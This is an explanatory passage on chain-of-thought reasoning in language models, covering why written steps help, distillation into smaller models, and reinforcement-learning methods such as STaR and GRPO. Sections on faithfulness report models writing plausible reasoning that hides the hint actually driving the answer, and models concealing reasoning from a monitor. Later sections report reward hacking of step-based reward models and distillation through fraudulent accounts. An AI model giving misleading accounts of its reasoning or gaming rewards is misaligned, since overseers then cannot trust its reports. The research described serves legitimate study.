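Everything in a chain of thought comes from the prompt and from what the model has already learned, so it isn't obvious why writing it down should help. Researchers have mainly offered three explanations: the steps let the model do more computation in sequence, they replace one hard prediction with several easier ones, or the extra tokens help regardless of their content.

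### More computation in sequence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it produces the next token. Once the model has written out an intermediate result, it starts again at the first layer to compute the next token, with that result already available.

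Shuffling cards is a good example. Suppose five cards start in the order A B C D E:

| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cards | B A C D E |
| Move the last card to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the second and fifth cards | E D A C B |

Suppose a model is given a list of shuffles and asked for the final order of the objects. To answer immediately, it has to combine the whole list within its fixed number of layers. If it instead writes the order after every shuffle, it needs only the previous line and one instruction for each step.

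Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a numerical version of this task. The models solved it well with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as picking one of five numbers at random. As a control, they trained other models to predict the intermediate orders without receiving those predictions back as input. These models also failed on longer lists, so the extra training information alone does not explain the benefit.

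Theorists have tried to prove that the limit applies to every transformer, however it is trained. They compare the network to a circuit of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their size grows no faster than some power of the input length. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The card problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰, so it lies outside TC⁰ unless the two classes are equal. Most theorists believe the classes differ, but the proofs have to assume this.

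Under the same assumption, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar limit for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. For direct answers, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to grow impractically wide as the problems got longer. With written steps, a transformer of constant size is enough, with five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations. (Both tasks use arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps the set of possible numbers finite.)

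How much the steps add depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of n tokens:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more, with no known practical example |
| Proportional to n | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the five cards |
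| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A transformer can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on the number of steps, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

These theorems have important limits. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume a slightly altered transformer design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for every input length. A proof that suitable parameters exist also does not show that training will find them. Feng and colleagues therefore ran experiments as well. Three-layer transformers trained on worked solutions got almost everything right, including equations that needed about 500 tokens of working, while deeper models trained to answer directly did much worse.

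In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved that if someone replaces an existing model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on it, accuracy can't exceed what a fixed-depth circuit could achieve on the same task. They tested this on a problem related to the card problem, with 60 possible answers. Small transformers that wrote every intermediate result were right every time, even on sequences of 128 operations. When they replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained without a chain could follow about 8 operations with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight.

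Those last figures also show that depth can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-32B is much deeper than any of these small models, but when the same problem was put into words, it scored no more than 3% without its chain, even with only four operations. With its chain, it scored 62%. The Baker Middle School problem takes just a division and a multiplication, so Olmo-3-7B probably had enough layers to solve it directly, but it apparently hadn't learned to.

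### Easier predictions

Writing out the steps may help because training data often covers related facts separately but rarely together. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia article on France names Paris as the capital, and the article on Paris describes its climate, but the article on France usually doesn't mention the climate of Paris. If a model trained on such articles first writes that the capital is Paris, it can then predict the climate from "Paris", a link that is much more common in its training data than the direct one from France to its capital's climate.

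In symbols, let A be what the question gives, B the intermediate fact and C the answer. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. The model can learn both factors on the right even if A and C never appear together in its training data.

Prystawski and colleagues tested this in artificial worlds of 100 linked variables, each either 0 or 1. Every training example showed only some of the variables, usually ones close together in the network of links, and certain pairs never appeared in the same example. The researchers then gave a small transformer one variable from such a pair and asked for the probability of the other. When it answered directly, its estimates tended to reflect how common each value was overall, rather than the variable it had been given. When it first generated values for the variables in between,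 its estimates came much closer to the true probability, but generating irrelevant variables did not help.

The benefit of intermediate steps depended on the training data. For pairs of variables that had appeared together, direct answers were already almost perfect. If the training examples grouped variables that had little to do with one another, the model never learned reliable links, and intermediate steps could not make up for that. Real text is far messier than this artificial data, but the result fits the earlier finding that worked examples mostly draw on abilities a model already has.

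Splitting up a question only pays off if the individual steps are reliable. If every step has to be right and each has an independent chance p of being right, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Suppose a model gets 30% of a set of problems right when it answers directly. Working through five steps with 90% accuracy on each would nearly double its score, but 70% accuracy on each would lower it. This may partly explain why worked examples made the smallest models slightly worse in 2022. The calculation assumes every step must be right, so it is too pessimistic for a model that notices and corrects its mistakes, and correction matters more as chains get longer.

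### Extra tokens without content

Each additional token also gives the network another position at which to compute, even if the token is only a dot. But in 2022 Wei and colleagues found no real benefit from adding dots, and later tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 showed none either.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use a string of dots in place of written reasoning steps. In one task, the model had to decide whether a list contained three entries whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. The entries 15, 75 and 20 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 5 + 5 + 0 both equal 10. A small transformer reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer but failed without them. Dots suit this task because the network can check different pairs of entries at different dots in parallel.

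However, the model learned to use the dots only when its training data included written solutions that split the task into independent checks. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning, did not teach it to use them. Dots also don't remove the limit on sequential work. They let the model do more computation in parallel but don't add layers, so with any polynomial number of dots it still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

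Since then, some large models have benefited from filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt had models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without filler such as a row of numbers before the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports similar results for two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, along with Greenblatt's figures for Gemini 3 Pro.

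| Model | Task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fairly easy competition mathematics | 45% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Questions that link three facts | 18% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Adding a number to a remembered fact | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Adding two remembered facts | 21% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Short systems of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | Short systems of equations | 18% | 36% |

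One question was to add 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Brauer and colleagues could detect intermediate values, such as Mozart's age, in the network's internal activity at the filler positions. The pattern looked like the model's ordinary direct computation spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value became detectable just before the model wrote it. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had no question to process yet.

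Extra tokens alone help some recent models, so the 2022 result with dots no longer holds in general. But on harder problems, they provide little of the benefit of written reasoning. When He and colleagues replaced four reasoning models' chains of thought with filler, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points.

### Which questions benefit

If written steps help mainly by carrying intermediate results forward, they should help most with calculation and logic. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague and colleagues (2024) combined results from earlier papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions, comparing direct answers with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. Consistent with this explanation, the gains from chain-of-thought were large in mathematics and formal logic and much smaller elsewhere.

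On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, models were almost equally accurate with and without written steps unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit of writing out the steps came from carrying out symbolic operations more accurately, though a dedicated solver program was more accurate still. The study appeared in the same month as o1-preview, so its results describe prompted models, not ones trained to write long chains of thought.

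Tests by He and colleagues extend the mathematical findings to reasoning models. When forced to answer without a useful chain of thought, Qwen3-32B still solved about a third of MATH-500 but almost nothing on AIME. Across four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones could solve more of MATH-500 directly, but the share of accuracy that depended on the chain stayed about the same.

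### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Better scores don't prove that a model follows the steps it writes. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted patterns in few-shot examples that pushed models towards particular answers. The models often gave those answers with plausible reasoning that never mentioned the pattern. The same year, Lanham and colleagues edited, shortened or replaced chains of thought and found signs that the answer did not always depend on them, especially in larger models.

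Those models are now old, but tests on reasoning models in 2025, including the hint experiments by Chen and colleagues, found the same kind of gap. Arcuschin and colleagues found after-the-fact justifications even without a planted hint, when they asked models to compare two things. But Emmons and colleagues found that when a task is too hard to do without writing out the reasoning, models struggle to hide that reasoning from a monitor unless they get substantial help. A hint makes a question easy, so a model can adopt the hinted answer without needing its chain of thought.

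On hard mathematics, the chain clearly matters. He and colleagues let Qwen3-32B finish its reasoning on AIME 2024, then cut the chain short and made the model answer immediately:

| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers | Problems whose answer already appeared in the kept part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model's accuracy roughly matched how often the text already contained the answer. Shuffling the sentences of the full chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while scrambling the individual tokens lowered it as much as deleting the chain. The sentence-shuffling result doesn't show that order is unimportant during reasoning, because the chain was already complete and the model only had to find the sentence with the result.

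Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, looked at individual steps. They stopped a model after each step, generated 50 continuations from that point, and counted how many reached the same final answer as the original response. The importance of a step is the change in that probability:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the probability given the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the probability after adding step a. In one geometry problem, a suggestion to recheck the setup changed nothing. A later, similar-looking remark about the position of one point led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

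For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the probability of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, and the share was lower with thinking on. With thinking on, 61% of responses were more likely than not to end correctly at every stage, up from 24% with it off. Du and colleagues infer that the model has effectively solved those problems before it starts writing. That goes too far, because every continuation still includes the rest of the reasoning, so a high probability at the start may just mean that the model reliably writes steps that work.

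The same distinction applies to single steps. If a model always calculates 834 / 2 = 417, the step scores zero on this measure because the model would have written it anyway, but removing 417 from the text could still ruin the answer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step can have no measured importance. Their low figures are therefore compatible with the large losses He and colleagues saw when they deleted whole chains.

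Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 everyday moral disputes, with and without a hint suggesting a verdict. Without the hint, 58% of responses contained at least one step that clearly shifted the answer, compared with 15% with it. The hint raised the model's agreement with the suggested verdict from 37% to 95%. In most responses with the hint, the prompt had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began.

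The theorem by He and colleagues requires only that later computation use the chain's content, so an answer can depend on a chain that is not honest or even readable. A reader also can't easily pick out the steps that mattered. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify them from the text, and even the best model got only about one-ninth of the highest score that the accuracy of the measurements allowed. Models trained for the task did much better on responses with wrong answers, but still missed most of the important steps in responses with correct answers.

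## How do fine-tuning and distillation build step-by-step reasoning into a model?

Fine-tuning can make a model reason step by step by default, whereas a prompt affects only the response that follows it. Developers collect responses in which a model reasons before it answers, then train a model to produce them from the question alone.

### From a prompted response to a training example

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, gave a large teacher model, text-davinci-002, a set of questions followed by "Let's think step by step". They discarded every response with a wrong final answer and fine-tuned much smaller students on the rest, leaving out the instruction. On the Baker Middle School problem, their method would produce this training example:

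| Part | What the teacher reads or writes | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 834 students, or two-thirds of the school, take music. How many students attend the school? | Becomes the student's input |
| Instruction | Let's think step by step. | Disappears |
| Working | One third is 834 / 2 = 417. The whole school is 417 x 3 = 1,251. | Becomes text for the student to reproduce |
| Answer | 1,251 | Becomes text for the student to reproduce |

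With x for the question and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the teacher's working and answer, training reduces the loss

L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability. A token that the student already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The whole sum equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the full response, so lowering it makes the teacher's response more likely.

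Suppose the student would normally answer the question with just a number. The first word of the working is then improbable and adds a lot to the loss. The input no longer contains an instruction to reason, so the student can reduce that loss only by making such an opening more likely after the question itself. The numbers and stories vary across thousands of examples, but the working always follows the question, so the student learns to start reasoning without being told to.

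### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to respond as if it had seen a prompt that is no longer there. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed it as a way to save space and computation, since a model otherwise has to process the same prompt for every request. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on the text of a prompt, such as "Let's think step by step", might write that sentence more often without following it.

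*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the objective in compact form. With c for the prompt, p for the teacher and q for the student, it is the average over inputs x of

D_KL(p(y | c, x) ‖ q(y | x))

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they match. For one input, it can be split into two terms:

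D_KL = −Σ_y p(y | c, x) log q(y | x) − H

H is the entropy of the teacher's responses, which training the student doesn't change. The other term is the loss L averaged over all the responses the teacher might give. Fine-tuning on sampled responses therefore has the same goal, but uses the samples to estimate that average. If developers discard responses with wrong answers, as Ho and colleagues did, the student learns to match only the teacher's correct responses.

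The teacher can be the same model as the student. In Snell, Klein and Zhong's *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the two start with identical parameters and differ only in their prompts. On ten language tasks, a model scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers when its prompt included instructions and examples, but 9.0 without them. After context distillation, it scored 34.7 without them, while processing about one-eleventh as many tokens.

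The effect on reasoning depends on which part of the response developers keep. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues taught a small model to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out the steps, then trained a copy to give only the final answers. The copy's accuracy without written steps rose from 0% to 94.7%, which doesn't contradict the limits described earlier because addition is simple enough for a fixed-depth circuit. This training removed the chain of thought along with the prompt, so developers who want a model that reasons in writing have to remove only the instruction and keep the written steps.

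In the original form of distillation, the student learns from finished responses, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. In a newer form, on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses during training and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) used this approach to train system prompts for medical and safety tasks into a model in 50 steps, with 128 examples per step. On-policy distillation consistently outperformed the older method, including on tasks outside the training data.

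### Reasoning in instruction tuning

Google's Flan-PaLM, from 2022, was an early large model whose instruction tuning included chain-of-thought examples. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), the tuning covered 1,836 tasks, and the 540-billion-parameter version outperformed the original PaLM by 9.4% on average. Only nine of the tasks included written reasoning, so attributing much of the average gain to it would require further evidence.

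Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *The CoT Collection*, blame this imbalance for the poor step-by-step reasoning of smaller models trained on the same mixture. Flan-T5 models, which are among these, often wrote no reasoning after "Let's think step by step", so to test them, the researchers had to force them to write at least eight tokens before answering.

They then had OpenAI's Codex write 1.84 million rationales for 1,060 tasks and trained Flan-T5 further on these rationales. The table shows accuracy on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks that were not in the training data.

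| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 37.1% | 34.1% |
| After training on rationales | 36.2% | 38.4% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 41.0% | 38.6% |
| After training on rationales | 42.6% | 42.2% |

Before this training, writing out the reasoning made both models perform worse. Afterwards, it helped the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. The gains are modest for 1.84 million examples, but they show that step-by-step reasoning can carry over to new tasks.

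Kim and colleagues gave Codex the correct answer before it wrote each rationale, which they found crucial for quality. The student model learned to write the rationale before the answer, even though Codex had written it to explain an answer it already had.

### Large teachers and small students

Ho and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 with 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters, far below the apparent minimum size for chain-of-thought prompting. Their teacher had 175 billion. These are some of the results for the largest student:

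| Test | Teacher | Student told to think step by step | Student trained on answers | Student trained on working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 78.9% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 33.3% |
| GSM8K | 40.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| SVAMP | 64.7% | 1.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% |
| Working out dates | 73.9% | 15.3% | 14.4% | 60.4% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 50.2% | 31.1% | 33.8% | 64.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.8% | 20.0% | 76.2% | 56.8% |

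Training on reasoning steps beat prompting on all six tests, and the student outperformed its teacher on one. But training on reasoning steps did worse than training on answers alone for short word problems and commonsense questions, and it barely helped on GSM8K.

The student learned more from several solutions to the same problem than from one. When Ho and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per problem and kept those with correct answers, accuracy rose to 53.3% on MultiArith and 30.3% on SVAMP. On the date problems, however, 27.6% of the teacher's responses with correct answers contained reasoning errors, though some of these responses still seemed useful for training.

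Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, got better results on GSM8K with a larger student, the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. Its accuracy was 8.1% after training on answers alone, 19.9% after training on GSM8K's human-written solutions, and 22.0% after training on solutions by PaLM. They also showed PaLM the correct answer before it wrote each solution, which raised its share of correct solutions from 60% to 79%. In the cases they inspected, PaLM had usually added a missing step or fixed a faulty one, not just copied the answer onto the same working.

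*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) trained T5 student models to produce answers and rationales as two separate tasks, so they could learn from the rationales without having to write any when answering. A student with 220 million parameters beat few-shot PaLM, a model more than 2,000 times its size, at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Beating PaLM took 770 million parameters on a set of short word problems and 11 billion on common-sense questions. Each student was trained for one kind of question, while PaLM had to handle all of them from a few examples.

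### Orca and Orca 2

By 2023, developers were training many open chatbots on ChatGPT's responses, and critics objected that these models copied its style without its ability. Vicuna, for example, was a 13-billion-parameter model trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's quality, but on Big-Bench Hard Vicuna reached only 48% of ChatGPT's score.

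Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Orca*, responded by collecting fuller explanations. The Microsoft team wrote 16 system prompts and combined them with questions from the Flan collection. In several prompts, they asked the teacher to think step by step and justify its steps. In others, they asked for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old, and one prompt was empty. In two, they told the teacher to answer a multiple-choice question before explaining the answer, so not all of the resulting data was chain of thought in the strict sense.

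Orca, also a 13-billion-parameter model, trained first on 5 million responses from ChatGPT and then on 1 million from GPT-4. ChatGPT was much cheaper, and its shorter responses were probably easier for a small model to learn from. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, Orca scored 41.7% with the full training and 37.2% with the GPT-4 responses alone. The full training also used more data, so the comparison doesn't show that starting with ChatGPT's responses mattered.

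| Model | Big-Bench Hard | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 23.3% | 29.3% |
| Orca | 49.7% | 41.7% |
| ChatGPT | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4 | 67.4% | 62.0% |

Part of Orca's lead over Vicuna came from answering in the right format. Vicuna scored 1.2% on a task about the order of seven objects, where guessing would give about 14%. It often didn't follow the requested format, and the scoring program counted only the first capital letter. The prompts also ended with a cue for an immediate answer, so these scores don't directly measure Orca's written reasoning. When tracking five or seven objects as they were swapped, a task that benefits from writing down intermediate results, Orca scored 15.6% and 14.0%, no better than guessing.

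Orca's training data included the system prompts, so the model could learn to explain when told to and to answer briefly otherwise. In *Orca 2*, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) wanted the model to select an approach without being told which to use. They argued that the best approach depends on both the task and the model, since a small model may need to work through a question that GPT-4 can answer at once.

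To illustrate the first point, they asked GPT-4 to put five sentences of a story in order. It got the answer wrong by default, with a standard chain-of-thought prompt, and when told to explain its answer. It succeeded only with instructions written for this kind of task, which told it to identify the theme, look for causes and effects, find the opening sentence and then arrange the rest.

For Orca 2, the researchers sorted tasks into groups and wrote a system prompt for each group that told GPT-4 which strategy to use, such as answering directly, reasoning step by step, or recalling relevant facts first. After GPT-4 responded, they replaced the specific prompt with a generic one about being a cautious and helpful assistant, a technique they call "prompt erasing". The student model therefore had to infer the strategy from the question.

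The 13-billion-parameter Orca 2 scored 59.1% on GSM8K with no system prompt, compared with 26.5% for the first Orca and 52.0% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. But Orca 2 had trained on GSM8K's practice problems and started from a newer base model than Orca, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of prompt erasing. Orca 2 also still depended somewhat on its prompt. Adding the generic system prompt raised its GSM8K score to 65.7% but lowered its score on a reading test from 82.9% to 79.2%.

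### Distilling reasoning models

Early teacher models wrote a few lines of working, while reasoning models write thousands of tokens, including checks and abandoned attempts, and their students learn to do the same. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which had learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, and six students distilled from it. DeepSeek trained the students by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of which involved reasoning, without using reinforcement learning.

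DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps. Its report on R1 gives these pass@1 scores:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% |
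| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% |

Even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the much larger one on AIME. Distillation was also far cheaper, not counting the cost of training the teacher. But the result comes from one reinforcement-learning run, and better methods might narrow the gap. Distilled students also tend to fall into loops more often than their teachers.

Far fewer examples can be enough if the student is already strong. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 carefully chosen problems with long, clear solutions. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its MATH-500 score from 79.4% to 94.8%. When they instead used 100,000 examples from an ordinary collection of mathematics solutions, the model scored only 6.5% on AIME, worse than before training. Another project, s1, got results similar to LIMO's with 1,000 examples.

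### Do students learn the skill or only the form?

Qwen2.5 had already seen a great deal of mathematics. The 817 solutions were too few to teach it competition mathematics, and mainly taught it to use what it knew in longer chains of reasoning. The objection that student models copy the form of reasoning is therefore partly right, but a model that already has the skills may still need to learn that form.

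Weaker students can learn to set up many problems that they can't calculate. Magister and colleagues ran their GSM8K student's solutions through a calculator that corrected each arithmetic step and carried the result forward, and accuracy rose from 22.0% to 38.2%. PaLM gained less than two points from the same correction.

Their student also struggled with problems longer than its training examples. After learning to join the last letters of two words, it got none of the three-word or four-word cases right, with or without training on written steps. On a coin-flipping task, where it had trained on two flips, training on steps raised its accuracy on three flips from 13.1% to 86.7%. The steps didn't help with four flips, where it scored 70.5% with them and 73.8% when trained on answers alone. Test problems that resemble the training problems can hide this weakness. Ho and colleagues found that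 many of their training and test problems came from the same templates. When they made sure that no template appeared in both sets, their students kept some reasoning ability.

Copying style alone wouldn't explain the gains Kim and colleagues found on new tasks, or the AIME scores of models distilled from R1. But the Orca models started from base models with limited knowledge, and Mitra and colleagues expect the base model to remain a constraint. They suggest using small reasoning models mainly with information supplied in the prompt.

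### Hidden reasoning and disputes over copying

Together, a question and a reasoning model's full output, with its detailed working and answer, are almost a finished training example. Anyone who can collect enough of these can train a competing model. When OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, it said it would show users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. It cited competitive advantage as one reason, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. Monitoring works best if the model can reason freely, and OpenAI did not want to show users the unfiltered reasoning.

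Hiding the chain of thought makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it, because a model can also write plausible reasoning for an answer it already has, as Codex and PaLM did for their students. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to a US congressional committee that month.

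Both companies have a commercial interest in these complaints, and outsiders can't easily check who owned which accounts. The companies don't object to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Its complaint is about false accounts and unauthorized use of Claude's output.

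## How does reinforcement learning train a model to reason?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so unlike distillation, it doesn't require a teacher that can already solve the problems. It does require a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Today's reasoning models depend on this method, but a simple version dates from March 2022, two months after the chain-of-thought paper.

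### STaR: a model as its own teacher

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, trained GPT-J on chains of thought that it had written itself. They needed a large set of questions with known answers, but only a few worked examples. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Put the worked examples before each question and have the model write a chain of thought and an answer.
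2. Keep every chain that ends in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. Keep the new chain if it reaches that answer.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the chains kept, leaving out the hints.
5. Start the next round with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

Without the third step, the model learns nothing from questions it can't yet solve, so progress eventually stops. In tests on addition, GPT-J at first got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. Without hints, it had to get good at adding numbers of one length before it made progress on the next. It learned several lengths at once when given hints, and its accuracy on two-digit sums reached 32% after a single round. After 16 rounds, it solved 89.5% of sums with one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model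 trained on answers alone.

| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Few-shot, with working | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR brought GPT-J almost level with a GPT-3 model about 30 times its size, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers. On GSM8K, GPT-J's score nearly doubled but stayed low. Hints made little difference there because they produced usable chains for only 0.5% of the training problems.

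The method checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning enters the training data whenever it leads to a right answer. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, a model that guesses is right a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to get more right answers, more of those answers followed faulty reasoning, and the trained models got worse. The method also needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, and it failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

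STaR looks like repeated fine-tuning, but it is close to a standard form of reinforcement learning. Suppose the goal is to maximise J, the expected number of right answers. With x for a question, y for its correct answer, and r and ŷ for the chain and answer the model writes, the direction in which to change the model's parameters is

∇J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y) × ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)]

where the sum runs over the questions and E is the average over the model's possible responses. The last factor is the change that would make a response more probable. The factor 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which has the same effect as throwing wrong attempts away.

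### Rewarding each step or only the answer

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, so rewarding each step might work better than rewarding only the answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The answer-based training used a method like STaR's, while the step-based training used human-written solutions and human judgements of individual steps.

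They also trained reward models, networks that score a response or part of one. They trained one kind on whether the final answer was right and the other on people's judgements of the steps. At test time, the system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose among them by majority vote or by a reward model's scores. The table's last column gives the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step, according to human raters.

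| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer rewards | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human-written solutions, then answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

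In the first two rows, the two approaches produced about the same number of wrong answers, but training on final answers alone left more faulty steps. The estimates in the last column are rough. The 12.4%, for example, could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to find a mistake.

The last row is surprising because a reward model trained only on final-answer labels did as well as one trained on judgements of individual steps. Its scores for partial solutions agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels. A reward model apparently has to learn something about whether the steps so far are right in order to predict whether the final answer will be correct.

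*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) reported a clearer result in favour of step labels on harder problems. The OpenAI team collected 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions and used them to train a reward model based on GPT-4. This model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. A solution whose three steps score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30 gets 0.29, so one doubtful step is enough to give it a low score.

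The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, now known as MATH-500, when choosing from many solutions to each. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of reward model learned from the same solutions.

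Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels make a better judge, but they did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether step labels also make a better reward. A model in training can find responses that a judge scores highly for the wrong reasons, a problem known as reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that reward models for steps are vulnerable to this because they learn from imperfect labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used trained labellers, yet according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), about 20% of its labels are wrong. A program that checks only the final answer is much harder to exploit.

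### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same question

STaR ignores wrong answers. *DeepSeekMath* introduced an algorithm that also learns from them, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of G attempts at one question and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the group, a quantity called its advantage:

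Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

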